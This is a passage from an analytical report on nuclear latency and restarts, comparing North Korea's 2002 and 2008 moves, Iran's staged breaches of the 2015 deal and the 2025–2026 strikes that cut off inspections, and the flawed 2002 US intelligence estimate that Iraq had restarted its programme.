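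North Korea stopped the disablement work on 14 August and announced this on 26 August, citing the principle of "action for action". It said it would soon consider restoring the plants. In September its staff moved equipment out of sealed storage and asked the IAEA to remove its seals from the reprocessing plant. They then barred inspectors from that plant and said they would bring in nuclear material within a week. Inspectors kept access to the reactor and the fuel fabrication plant, and the seals there stayed on. So North Korea threatened to restart only the plant it could restart fastest. Hecker thought that restart would take "a month or so".

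Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on North Korea's weapons, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *North Koreans Reverse Disablement, Kinda* (2008) that North Korea's steps amounted to little, because the operators could undo them by putting the equipment back and letting the monitors seal it again. He thought North Korea and the United States were "haggling over price", with Washington asking for both disablement and intrusive verification in return for one concession.

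The United States took North Korea off the list on 11 October, and a day later North Korea announced that it would resume dismantling and readmit the inspectors. PBS News Hour's *N. Korea to Resume Dismantling Nuclear Plant* (2008) reports that, under the agreed terms, inspectors could visit undeclared sites only by "mutual consent". Within two months, North Korea had won the delisting and weakened the verification demand without separating any plutonium. However, a Russian diplomat said that Moscow would suspend some of its energy aid in response to North Korea's pressure.

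The United States got little in return for its concession. The operators had removed 4,740 rods by mid-August, or about 20 a day since unloading began. By April 2009, when North Korea left the agreement, the total was about 6,400. After the concession, they removed roughly nine rods a day, less than half the earlier average.

### Latency as leverage

Both governments were trying to benefit from nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly soon without having built one. A state that keeps this ability on purpose is hedging. Ariel Levite's 2002 article *Never Say Never Again* popularized the term. *The implications of Iran's nuclear strategy* (Bowen and Moran, 2015) quotes his definition, which centres on "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons". The state need only appear to have that option, so hedging can work partly by bluff.

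*Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) argues that a state using such an option in negotiations must make two statements believable at once: that it will move towards a bomb if others refuse its demands, and that it will stop if they agree. Progress in the nuclear programme makes the threat more believable but the promise less so, because an advanced programme is hard to rein in and outsiders suspect its purpose. Volpe therefore expects a state to be in the best bargaining position when it has just learned to make fissile material, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". Further progress brings diminishing returns. His later book, which covers North Korea and Iran, again finds that more capacity does not mean more coercive power, according to New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*.

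Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, argues instead in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025) that being closer to a bomb helps a state deter its enemies, provided that its programme remains restrained, meaning that its leaders have not made a settled decision to build one. In 20 case studies and a set of statistical models, states with enrichment or reprocessing plants and restrained programmes had fewer crises with rivals. States that had the plants but seemed determined to build a weapon faced arms races and a risk of preventive attack.

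Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree partly because Volpe mainly studies how states win concessions, while Fuhrmann mainly studies how they avoid attack. Both treat reassurance as necessary for success. Levite and Dalton (2026) do too, warning in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that a threat without a credible promise of restraint can provoke the action it was meant to prevent.

Breaking limits in steps is a sensible response to Volpe's dilemma, because a small breach adds a little to the threat and leaves most of the promise intact. It works only while reversible steps remain, and Iran had taken most of them by early 2020.

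### What the steps won

| Step | What followed | Could the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea halts disablement and has seals removed, August–September 2008 | The United States takes it off the terrorism list in October | Yes, by returning equipment to sealed storage |
| Iran exceeds the stock and enrichment caps, July 2019 | No sanctions relief | Yes, by exporting or diluting uranium |
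| Iran restarts enrichment at Fordow, November 2019 | No sanctions relief | Yes, by stopping the centrifuges |
| Iran enriches to 20%, January 2021 | Talks from April, which Biden had already promised | Yes, by diluting the uranium |
| Iran ends the extra monitoring, February 2021 | The same talks | No, the gap in the centrifuge records is permanent |
| Iran enriches to 60% and runs advanced centrifuges in large numbers, from April 2021 | Talks collapse in August 2022; informal understanding in mid-2023 | Only the uranium, since the experience remains |

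North Korea had less leverage than Iran but did better because it asked the United States for something Washington had already offered and could grant with a signature. Iran asked the Europeans to make up for American sanctions, which they had tried and failed to do for a year. They first responded by rejecting "any ultimatums", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Breach Nuclear Deal*. The Trump administration could have lifted the sanctions but thought that doing so would invite more breaches. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, called Iran's 2020 law part of a campaign of "nuclear extortion".

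Biden did want a deal, but by then Iran had less to offer. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks proliferation, concluded that Iran's advanced centrifuges had made the one-year breakout time almost impossible to recover. Iran had meanwhile increased its demands. Naysan Rafati told USIP that Iran wanted the IAEA to close its investigations of undeclared sites, and wanted guarantees of future American compliance that no administration could give.

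Volpe's theory predicts this pattern of a large bargain in 2015 and poorer offers as the programme advanced. But Iran's demand for guarantees points to a problem on the American side. After 2018 Iran had good reason to doubt the American promise, and no Iranian technical restraint could have fixed that.

Iran's most tangible gain came from a partial retreat. In mid-2023 it slowed its production of 60% uranium under an informal understanding with Washington, and the Biden administration held off new action against its oil exports. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a 2026 study in the Texas National Security Review, credits Iran's latent capability with some further success after the Gaza war began that October. American officials twice talked the Europeans out of censuring Iran at the IAEA, in November 2023 and March 2024, fearing that Iran would expand its programme in response,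 but the IAEA's board censured Iran in June 2024.

Iran's threshold capability did not protect it from attack. In April 2024, with an Israeli strike expected, the Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites suggested that an attack on them could change the country's nuclear doctrine. Israel struck Iranian air defences that month and missile factories in October, and Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites themselves in June 2025. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* treats this as evidence against Fuhrmann, because Iran arguably met all his conditions. Two months before the bombing, Fuhrmann had written that Iran's weak point was that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a weapon. He may be right, but if restraint protects a country only when an adversary believes in it, the theory is hard to use to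 predict an attack.

### Two readings of Iran's timing

Some observers think American pressure and sabotage pushed Iran from one step to the next. Iran kept to the deal for a year after the United States left, and announced its plan to exceed the limits only after the Trump administration ended the waivers that had let eight countries buy Iranian oil, in early May 2019. Dennis Ross, a former US Middle East envoy, expected this to cut Iran's exports from about a million barrels a day to as little as 300,000. In The Hill's *Will Iran ‘break out’ for a nuclear weapon*, he argued that Iran had been trying to outlast Trump but had now decided to respond with pressure of its own. Iran's parliament advanced the December 2020 law two days after Fakhrizadeh's death. Iran announced 60% enrichment on 13 April 2021, two days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz, which it blamed on Israel. It reduced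 monitoring in June 2022, when the IAEA's board censured it, and began making 60% uranium at Fordow that November, when the board censured it again.

FDD uses many of the same events to argue the opposite. Throughout 2020 Iran claimed to be free of every enrichment limit but stayed below 5%. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Iran was still promising to return to full compliance if the other parties did. Then Americans elected Joe Biden, who had promised to rejoin the deal. Within six months Iran had enriched uranium to 20%, made its first uranium metal, cut back monitoring and, while its diplomats were negotiating with Biden's, reached 60%. Biden had by then withdrawn Trump's claim to have restored UN sanctions. If pressure had been driving the escalation, easing it should have slowed Iran down. On this reading, Iran had less to fear from Washington and wanted a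 stronger position before the talks.

Several facts fit this second reading badly. The Iranian parliament first approved its bill on the day of the 2020 US election, before the result was known. Iran began enriching to 20% when Trump still had sixteen days in office. Biden's easing was mostly in tone and enforcement, and Valerie Lincy told USIP in 2023 that he had not lifted any of the sanctions Trump had added. Most of the warning time was also gone before the election, since breakout time had fallen to about four months by February 2020.

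Provocation doesn't fully explain Iran's steps either. Iran dropped its last enrichment limits two days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020, which looks like retaliation, but its sixty-day timetable also called for another step on 3 January. The attack on Natanz may explain why Iran acted in April 2021, but not why it chose 60% enrichment, which has hardly any civilian use. Most likely, the sanctions made Iran start, and the prospect of a negotiating partner willing to offer concessions encouraged it to go as far as it did in 2021.

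Iran's 2023 slowdown is the closest thing to a test of what easing could achieve. In *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, Eisenstadt (2022) argued that Washington could use Iran's willingness to pause parts of its programme when it wanted relief. Iran slowed its output of 60% uranium in June 2023, after the two governments began discussing informal limits, but did not stop production. It returned to the faster rate in late November, just after the IAEA's board had again declined to censure it.

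## Did early warning of a restart change the outcome?

Early warning did not stop North Korea or Iran from restarting. North Korea gave written notice and cut the seals while IAEA inspectors were still at Yongbyon, but by its own account it was reprocessing the fuel rods before other governments had agreed what to do. Inspectors reported Iran's breaches for six years, and governments responded with talks, censures and sanctions until Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025. The bombing wrecked the known plants, but inspectors have not seen Iran's most highly enriched uranium since.

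### North Korea's eleven weeks

North Korea announced the restart itself, in a letter of 12 December 2002. That gave other governments about eleven weeks before the country could have separated its first significant quantity of plutonium, if its account of the work is right. On 6 January 2003, 25 days after the letter, the IAEA's board of 35 governments condemned the restart and told North Korea to restore the seals and cameras. ElBaradei said that North Korea had weeks to respond before he took the matter to the Security Council. Kerr reports that a State Department spokesman said on the same day that it was unclear whether the council would become involved.

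The IAEA board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on 12 February 2003. Council members discussed the case on 9 April and adopted nothing. By then, almost six weeks had passed since the eleven weeks of warning ended with the restart of the Yongbyon reactor.

The United States spent the first of those weeks deciding whether to talk to North Korea. On 3 January it required North Korea to dismantle its programmes "verifiably and visibly" before any negotiation. Four days later, in a joint statement with Japan and South Korea, it said it was willing to talk about how North Korea would meet its obligations but would offer nothing in return. The White House then ruled out discussing new oil shipments or a non-aggression pact, the two things North Korea seemed to want most. The next day, Colin Powell hinted in a newspaper interview that a pact might be negotiable.

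North Korea had said in December that a new freeze depended entirely on the American attitude, and its statement on leaving the NPT suggested that it might stop if Washington dropped its "hostile policy". The offer may not have been sincere, but nobody tested it while the spent fuel rods were still in the pond. American, Chinese and North Korean officials met in Beijing in late April, and the Six-Party Talks opened in August, two months after North Korea said it had finished reprocessing.

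### Why no government attacked Yongbyon

In September 2002 the Bush administration published a report that stressed pre-emptive attack on countries developing weapons of mass destruction and named North Korea as one of them. Yet in the joint statement of 7 January it declared that it had "no intention of invading". President Bush had said much the same in Seoul a year earlier, but according to Kerr many observers saw the written version as a more formal commitment.

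The danger to South Korea was probably reason enough for restraint. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and American intelligence agencies believed North Korea had already built one or two nuclear weapons. The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq, which it did in March. America's allies did not want a confrontation with North Korea either. South Korea's president, Kim Dae-jung, opposed even economic sanctions, and President-elect Roh Moo-hyun took a similar view. Japan condemned the restart but kept its own channel to Pyongyang open, and Russia and China called for dialogue.

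Washington also had few milder penalties left. The consortium had suspended the oil shipments in November, before North Korea announced the restart, so Washington could no longer threaten to stop them. A State Department official described the remaining pressure as the loss of future diplomatic and economic benefits, which was a weak threat because North Korea had just given up the benefits it already had.

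An attack would also have had to come before mid-January, while the rods were still in one known building. Once chemists had separated the plutonium, the few kilograms of metal could have been anywhere in the country, and bombing Yongbyon would have stopped only further production. That left about five weeks for an attack rather than eleven, and bombing the pond would have risked scattering radioactive material.

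### Six years of reports on Iran

The warnings about Iran were early and frequent, but they did not trigger any automatic response. Iran's safeguards agreement does not limit enrichment, so Iran did not violate that agreement by exceeding the caps in the 2015 deal, and the IAEA's board had no direct legal ground to punish Iran.

The deal included a penalty procedure that diplomats call snapback. Any government still in the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. Suspended UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most of the council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany still had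 the right but did not use it, because doing so would have ended the agreement they were trying to save. The United States could no longer threaten to reimpose its own sanctions because it had already done so in 2018, before Iran's first breach.

Iran's cutback of monitoring in February 2021 was more serious for inspectors than any single breach, but governments responded in much the same way. That September, Western powers dropped a planned board resolution rebuking Iran after it agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited Rafael Grossi to Tehran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Grossi went in November and later told the board that the negotiations had been "inconclusive" (Grossi, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). France wanted the board to help send Iran a strong message, but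 diplomats expected no action before talks on reviving the deal resumed on 29 November.

Governments were cautious because acting on inspectors' reports could leave them with fewer reports. When the board censured Iran in June 2022, Iran cut monitoring further. Iran could use the threat of further cuts to deter governments, which usually chose to keep the access they had. As late as November 2024, according to the IAEA (2024), Grossi could tour the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which were still under regular inspection.

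### From inspection to bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in almost twenty years. Israel attacked the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). A leaked US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while other American officials estimated about two years.

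Later that month, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives Iran's stated reasons as safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

Britain, France and Germany used snapback on 28 August 2025, more than six years after Iran's first breach, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. They had offered to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. But their right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October, and that deadline influenced the timing at least as much as anything inspectors had just reported. By then inspectors could no longer measure the stockpile that the sanctions were supposed to limit.

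The second attack came on 28 February 2026, again while American and Iranian officials were negotiating. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and they also hit nuclear facilities during the war. The IAEA (2026) reports that its immediate task was to watch for radiological emergencies. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the two sides reached a memorandum in June under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The ceasefire collapsed three weeks later, on 8 July.

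### Time or will?

Negotiators based the 2015 deal on the idea that a longer breakout time gives governments a real chance to respond. The rival view is that governments respond when they are willing and the military risk is acceptable, however much time they have.

The timing of the responses fits the second view better. Iran's breakout time was still about four months in February 2020, and the reports of its breaches did not lead to UN sanctions or an attack. The breakout time had fallen to about a week by March 2022, and more than three years passed before anyone bombed the plants. North Korea announced its second reactor restart five months before steam appeared in 2013, and no government stopped it.

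By June 2025 Iran was far easier to attack than it had been in 2022. Israel had struck its air defences and missile factories the year before, and had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack. The American president was also prepared to join in. By contrast, the risk to Seoul from an attack on North Korea never fell, and North Korea's arsenal has since made an attack even more dangerous.

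Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium also grew during those three years, so the threat was increasing as the risk of attacking fell. The timing can't fully separate the effects of these two changes.

Iran had a breakout time of about a week for three years, but inspectors never reported that it was producing weapons-grade uranium. Fear of being caught may be part of the reason, in which case early warning worked without leaving visible evidence. It is equally possible that Iran's leaders had not decided to build a bomb, or thought that having the option was more useful than having the weapon. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

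If a dash to weapons-grade uranium takes a year, other governments can wait until inspectors catch it, but if it takes a week, they may have to attack on suspicion or risk being too late. Israel attacked in 2025 although inspectors had not detected such a dash. The short breakout time probably strengthened its case for going first, and Iran's weakened defences made that feasible. On this reading, the one-year breakout time under the 2015 deal was valuable mainly because it allowed Iran's opponents to hold back.

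A longer breakout time might have left room for a bargain with North Korea. If the spent fuel had been abroad in 2002, the talks that began in August 2003 would have started well before the country had any new plutonium, though they might still have failed.

### What force did to inspection

Inspectors have to track nuclear material continuously, using measurements, seals and cameras, because after a gap they can't assume that what they find is everything there was. They call this continuity of knowledge. In Iran, inspectors had been losing it for centrifuges since 2021, and the bombing ended it for uranium.

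| Period | What inspectors could reach in Iran |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Natanz daily, plus centrifuge workshops and stores |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Enrichment plants and uranium stocks, but no longer the workshops |
| Late June to September 2025 | Very little, after Iran suspended cooperation |
| Autumn 2025 | Many undamaged sites, but none of the bombed ones |
| March to August 2026 | Almost nothing |
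| September to November 2026 | The Bushehr nuclear power plant only |

The partial recovery in autumn 2025 followed a September agreement between Iran and the IAEA in Cairo. The agreement covered inspections at undamaged facilities, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, an Iranian news report. The new war reversed most of that recovery. By mid-September 2026, Grossi was warning that inspectors had had virtually no access for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

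Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. In March 2026, Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency told its members in November it could not confirm that Iran had diverted no declared material.

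Inspectors also can't find one of Iran's declared plants. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the day of the board's finding. The IAEA had arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. According to a confidential agency report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency knows neither the plant's exact location nor whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe that it is in the Isfahan tunnels. For purposes of warning, the plant is therefore little better than a secret one.

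In the earlier equation for response time (W = R + P − D), the attacks probably lengthened P, the time to make a bomb's worth of material, because Iran lost most of its known centrifuges. The attacks also made the detection delay, D, unknown, when it had been about a day. Whether governments now have more time to respond depends on how much uranium and how many centrifuges survived, and inspectors can't measure either.

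Iran and its critics disagree about who is to blame for inspectors' lack of access. In September 2026 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Two months later, according to Murphy, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that no technical reason prevented inspectors from going back. Iran's refusal looks at least partly like a choice, because President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. But Iran allowed inspectors into the enrichment plants until the day Israel attacked, so the bombing prompted that choice. Iran's opponents now have to bargain for access that inspectors used to have routinely.

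The formal route through the Security Council is also blocked. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the council. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the last such report, in 2006, led the council to demand that Iran halt some of its nuclear work and then to impose sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto any council action. The old sanctions had returned a year earlier without needing the council to vote for them.

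The attackers went back to war eight months after the first strikes, and six months into that war the nuclear question was still unresolved, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026). Bombs can reach fixed centrifuge halls, but uranium in small containers can be moved, and Iran had years of warning that an attack might come. Advocates of the strikes can still make a serious argument that wrecking a programme a week from bomb material was worth more than watching it, and they may turn out to be right if most of the uranium is buried beyond recovery.

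The uranium has also become the main obstacle to a settlement. Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, called keeping the uranium in the country one of Iran's red lines, though he thought a fair solution was possible. He also wanted guarantees that Washington was serious, after two rounds of talks had ended in bombing. President Trump said Iran wanted a deal, but not one he could accept. On 29 November Araqchi said there was nothing new in the negotiations.

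## Why was Iraq wrongly thought to have restarted?

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly told Congress that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq still had the scientists, Saddam Hussein still wanted a bomb, and inspectors had been gone for almost four years. But American investigators who searched the country after the invasion of March 2003 found that the programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to revive it had shrunk ever since. In 1990 the agencies had made the opposite mistake and missed most of Iraq's nuclear work, including a plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards.

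### What inspectors had dismantled by 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of its banned weapons (quoted in UNSCOM 1997). The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, with UNSCOM's help.

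Iraq's most developed method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter ones curve more tightly. Iraq was also working on centrifuges. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors blew up more than 50,000 square metres of floor space at the enrichment and weapons sites, and destroyed or disabled about 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. By February 1994 they had also flown out all the known weapon-usable uranium and plutonium. This dismantlement went much further than the disablement at Yongbyon.

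The IAEA's August 1998 report to its board, *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq*, found no sign that Iraq could still make weapon-usable material in any practical amount. By then, inspectors had made almost 1,500 monitoring visits, most of them unannounced. They warned that they could still miss things that are easy to hide, such as centrifuge parts, computer studies of weapons or a small test cascade.

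Iraq also kept its experienced nuclear scientists and ordinary factories that could do some weapons work, which were outside the inspectors' mandate. The IAEA allowed about 2.5 tons of uranium enriched to 2.5% to stay in the country.

Iraq's record of deception made all of this look worse. In 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots while a convoy drove enrichment equipment out of the back gate of a camp that inspectors were trying to enter. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) by David Albright, who had taken part in the inspections.

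Saddam had tolerated inspections in the hope that the UN would lift its sanctions, but by 1998 he had given up that hope. On 5 August Iraq barred inspectors from all sites except those it routinely declared. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in mid-December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq did not let inspectors resume work until November 2002, except for a yearly IAEA visit to check the stored uranium.

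### The October 2002 estimate

For two years after the inspectors left, American analysts did not conclude that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. In 1999 they noted that Iraq had more opportunity for secret research but that they had no specific evidence of any. In December 2000 they still judged that Iraq had taken no major steps to rebuild the program. This history comes from *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter by the presidential commission that Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb chaired.

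The analysts changed their minds because of aluminium tubes. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength alloy, 7075-T6, and they got samples when a shipment was seized abroad. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes as centrifuge rotors, the cylinders that spin the gas.

In September 2002, with Congress debating war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by all the American intelligence agencies. The agencies had never produced one devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, from the committee's later inquiry. In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the resulting estimate, most agencies judged that Iraq had begun rebuilding its nuclear programme at about the time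 the inspectors left. They expected Iraq to have a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it could buy the fissile material abroad.

The October 2002 US National Intelligence Estimate relied mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes as evidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. It also cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, the regrouping of its nuclear scientists, and activity at several suspect sites. It mentioned reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, including up to 500 tons from Niger, but most agencies put little weight on them.

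Two agencies disagreed, but about different things.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, Defense Intelligence Agency and most others | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Probably not; rockets were more likely | Yes, because of the other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No; rockets were far more likely | The evidence was inadequate |

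The Department of Energy had the government's best centrifuge experts, and the State Department relied on them. Without the tubes, the evidence was very weak. The magnets were probably for missiles, and nobody could show that Iraq had obtained the other equipment. An Energy Department analyst told the Robb-Silberman commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding, though he denied any political pressure.

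Few of these doubts reached the public. The version published that October left out the State Department's dissent, which appeared only when the White House released excerpts of the classified text in July 2003.

### The tubes and the forged documents

The tubes had the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness as those in an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made, copied from an Italian design. Iraq had declared this to the IAEA in 1996. US Army rocket specialists nevertheless advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, though they later admitted to the Senate that light rockets typically use this alloy. When a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian rocket's specifications, the agency refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

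Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the tubes as centrifuge rotors for the CIA and found that they could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, which could have made 170 to 260 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. If that was weapons-grade, each machine would have done about a third of a separative work unit a year, compared with 0.9 for the oldest Iranian model. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a first bomb had ever run anywhere near that many centrifuges. An order that large makes more sense for rockets, because an army uses them up.

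When the IAEA's inspectors returned, they concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. They also quickly recognised that the documents behind the Niger reports were forgeries. One document described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. American officials had received copies in October 2002, but the CIA did not check them properly until after President Bush had spoken of African uranium in his State of the Union address in January. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme.

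Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published in July 2004, defended Britain's claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, because the claim rested on other intelligence, including a visit by Iraqi officials to Niger in 1999. American investigators in Iraq found no sign that the visit concerned uranium. They found only one offer of uranium after 1991, from a Ugandan businessman, which Iraq had turned down. Even if Butler was right, seeking uranium ore would not show that Iraq had a plant to enrich it.

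### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Pentagon and the CIA set up the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons, and it worked from May 2003 to September 2004. It found that Iraq had stopped all enrichment work in 1991, and judged that Iraq had done no work on weapon design after that year. Investigators did find work that could have helped a bomb programme, such as fast electrical switches for an experimental rail gun, but no evidence linking that work to one.

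Saddam did want to recreate his weapons programmes once sanctions had ended, mainly because he feared Iran, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group's chapter on his aims. He never put this in a written plan, and his subordinates inferred it from occasional remarks. He also had a strong reason to wait, because the discovery of a banned programme could have undone his progress in escaping the sanctions. American analysts counted his wish for a bomb as evidence of a restart, although that wish also gave him cause to hold off until sanctions ended.

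Meanwhile the programme was declining. From about 1992 the government moved its nuclear scientists to other military work, and many left the country as the economy worsened. In the late 1990s Saddam raised salaries and gave some of the remaining scientists new projects, some of which preserved useful skills. But former officials told the investigators that Iraq could not have rebuilt the programme in 2002 even if he had ordered it. Charles Duelfer, who led the group in its final months, said that the time Iraq needed to build a weapon "tended to increase for the duration of the sanctions" (The Washington Times, 2004).

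Much of this comes from interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution and so had reason to play down their own part, and looters had stripped some of the sites before investigators arrived. But the main finding does not depend on the prisoners' honesty, because an enrichment programme of the kind the agencies had described needs machines, factories and uranium gas. In more than a year of searching a country they controlled, the investigators found none of these.

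### How capacity became a restart

The intelligence agencies guessed that Iraq had probably restarted because it had the people to rebuild, its leader wanted a bomb, and from December 1998 no inspectors were there to stop him. This was a reasonable guess, but it showed only that Iraq could have attempted a restart and that one would have been hard to detect. It did not show that Saddam had ordered a restart or that his engineers could have carried it out.

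Outside experts reasoned in the same way. In *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998), David Albright and Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official, estimated that Iraq could make a bomb within two to twelve months if it obtained the fissile material. They thought it would need more than a year if it had done no weapon work since the 1991 Gulf War, which they considered unlikely. As far as the Iraq Survey Group could later tell, Iraq had done no such work. By 2002 Albright was writing that the absence of inspectors raised "deep concern" that Iraq was making steady progress.

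The date that the 2002 estimate gave for Iraq's restart shows how little evidence there was for one. The agencies chose December 1998 because inspectors left then, not because of anything Iraq was known to have done. Their own assessment of December 2000 had found no major steps toward a restart. The estimate's expected date for a bomb, 2007 to 2009, doesn't fit a 1998 start either. American analysts had long thought that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material for a bomb, so a program restarted in December 1998 would have produced it between the end of 2003 and the end of 2005. Counting five to seven years from 2002 gives 2007 to 2009. If the agencies reached their date that way, they were implying that Iraq had been rebuilding for almost four years without getting closer to a bomb.

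What happened next was a failure to test the guess. There is a standard rule for how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind:

odds of a restart after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing it if Iraq had restarted ÷ chance of seeing it if Iraq had not)

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. It would have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement should not have changed the odds that they were for centrifuges. The CIA and the army's specialists called it a cover story and took it as support for their view. The tubes themselves should probably have lowered the odds, since a rocket factory would order exactly those tubes and a centrifuge designer would want wider ones with thinner walls. Iraq already owned 500 tons of 120-millimetre aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better, and it was using them in its rocket work.

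The agencies also treated Iraq's stored uranium as a danger, noting that Iraq could divert the 2.5% enriched material between yearly inspections and enrich it further for about two bombs. But the IAEA had checked the uranium in January 2002 and reported nothing missing. That was evidence against a restart, though weak, since a careful cheat would leave that material until last.

The Robb-Silberman commission criticised analysts for letting their original guess become a presumption that had to be disproved, and for not telling policymakers how thin the evidence was. It did not blame them for the guess itself, and it found no sign that politicians had pressed them to change their judgements. Butler found a similar habit in Britain, where over-reaction to earlier mistakes had coloured assessments. The mistake that most influenced both countries was underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme before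 the Gulf War.

### The error of 1990

In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated weapons programme. Iraq had a very large one. According to Albright, it pursued at least five methods of enrichment, at a cost of more than $1 billion. Much of the work was done at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The areas under safeguards covered little more than a quarter of the site, and the inspectors had no routine access to the rest.

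In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within six months from the declared fuel of two research reactors, one French and one Soviet. The usable fuel consisted of 175 elements containing 39.5 kg of uranium, enriched to 84% on average. It held about 33 kg of uranium-235, or 1.3 significant quantities, all under IAEA safeguards.

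Iraqi engineers planned to dissolve the fuel in the shielded cells of an existing French-built laboratory at Tuwaitha, turn the uranium into metal and enrich part of it further in a small cascade. By mid-January 1991, five months after the order, the dissolving unit was ready and workers had cut the ends off one fresh fuel element. Bombing began on 17 January and wrecked the building. The cascade was well behind schedule and the weapon design was unfinished. Several inspectors later estimated that, without the war, Iraq could have finished a crude device by the end of 1991, though not one that would fit on a missile.

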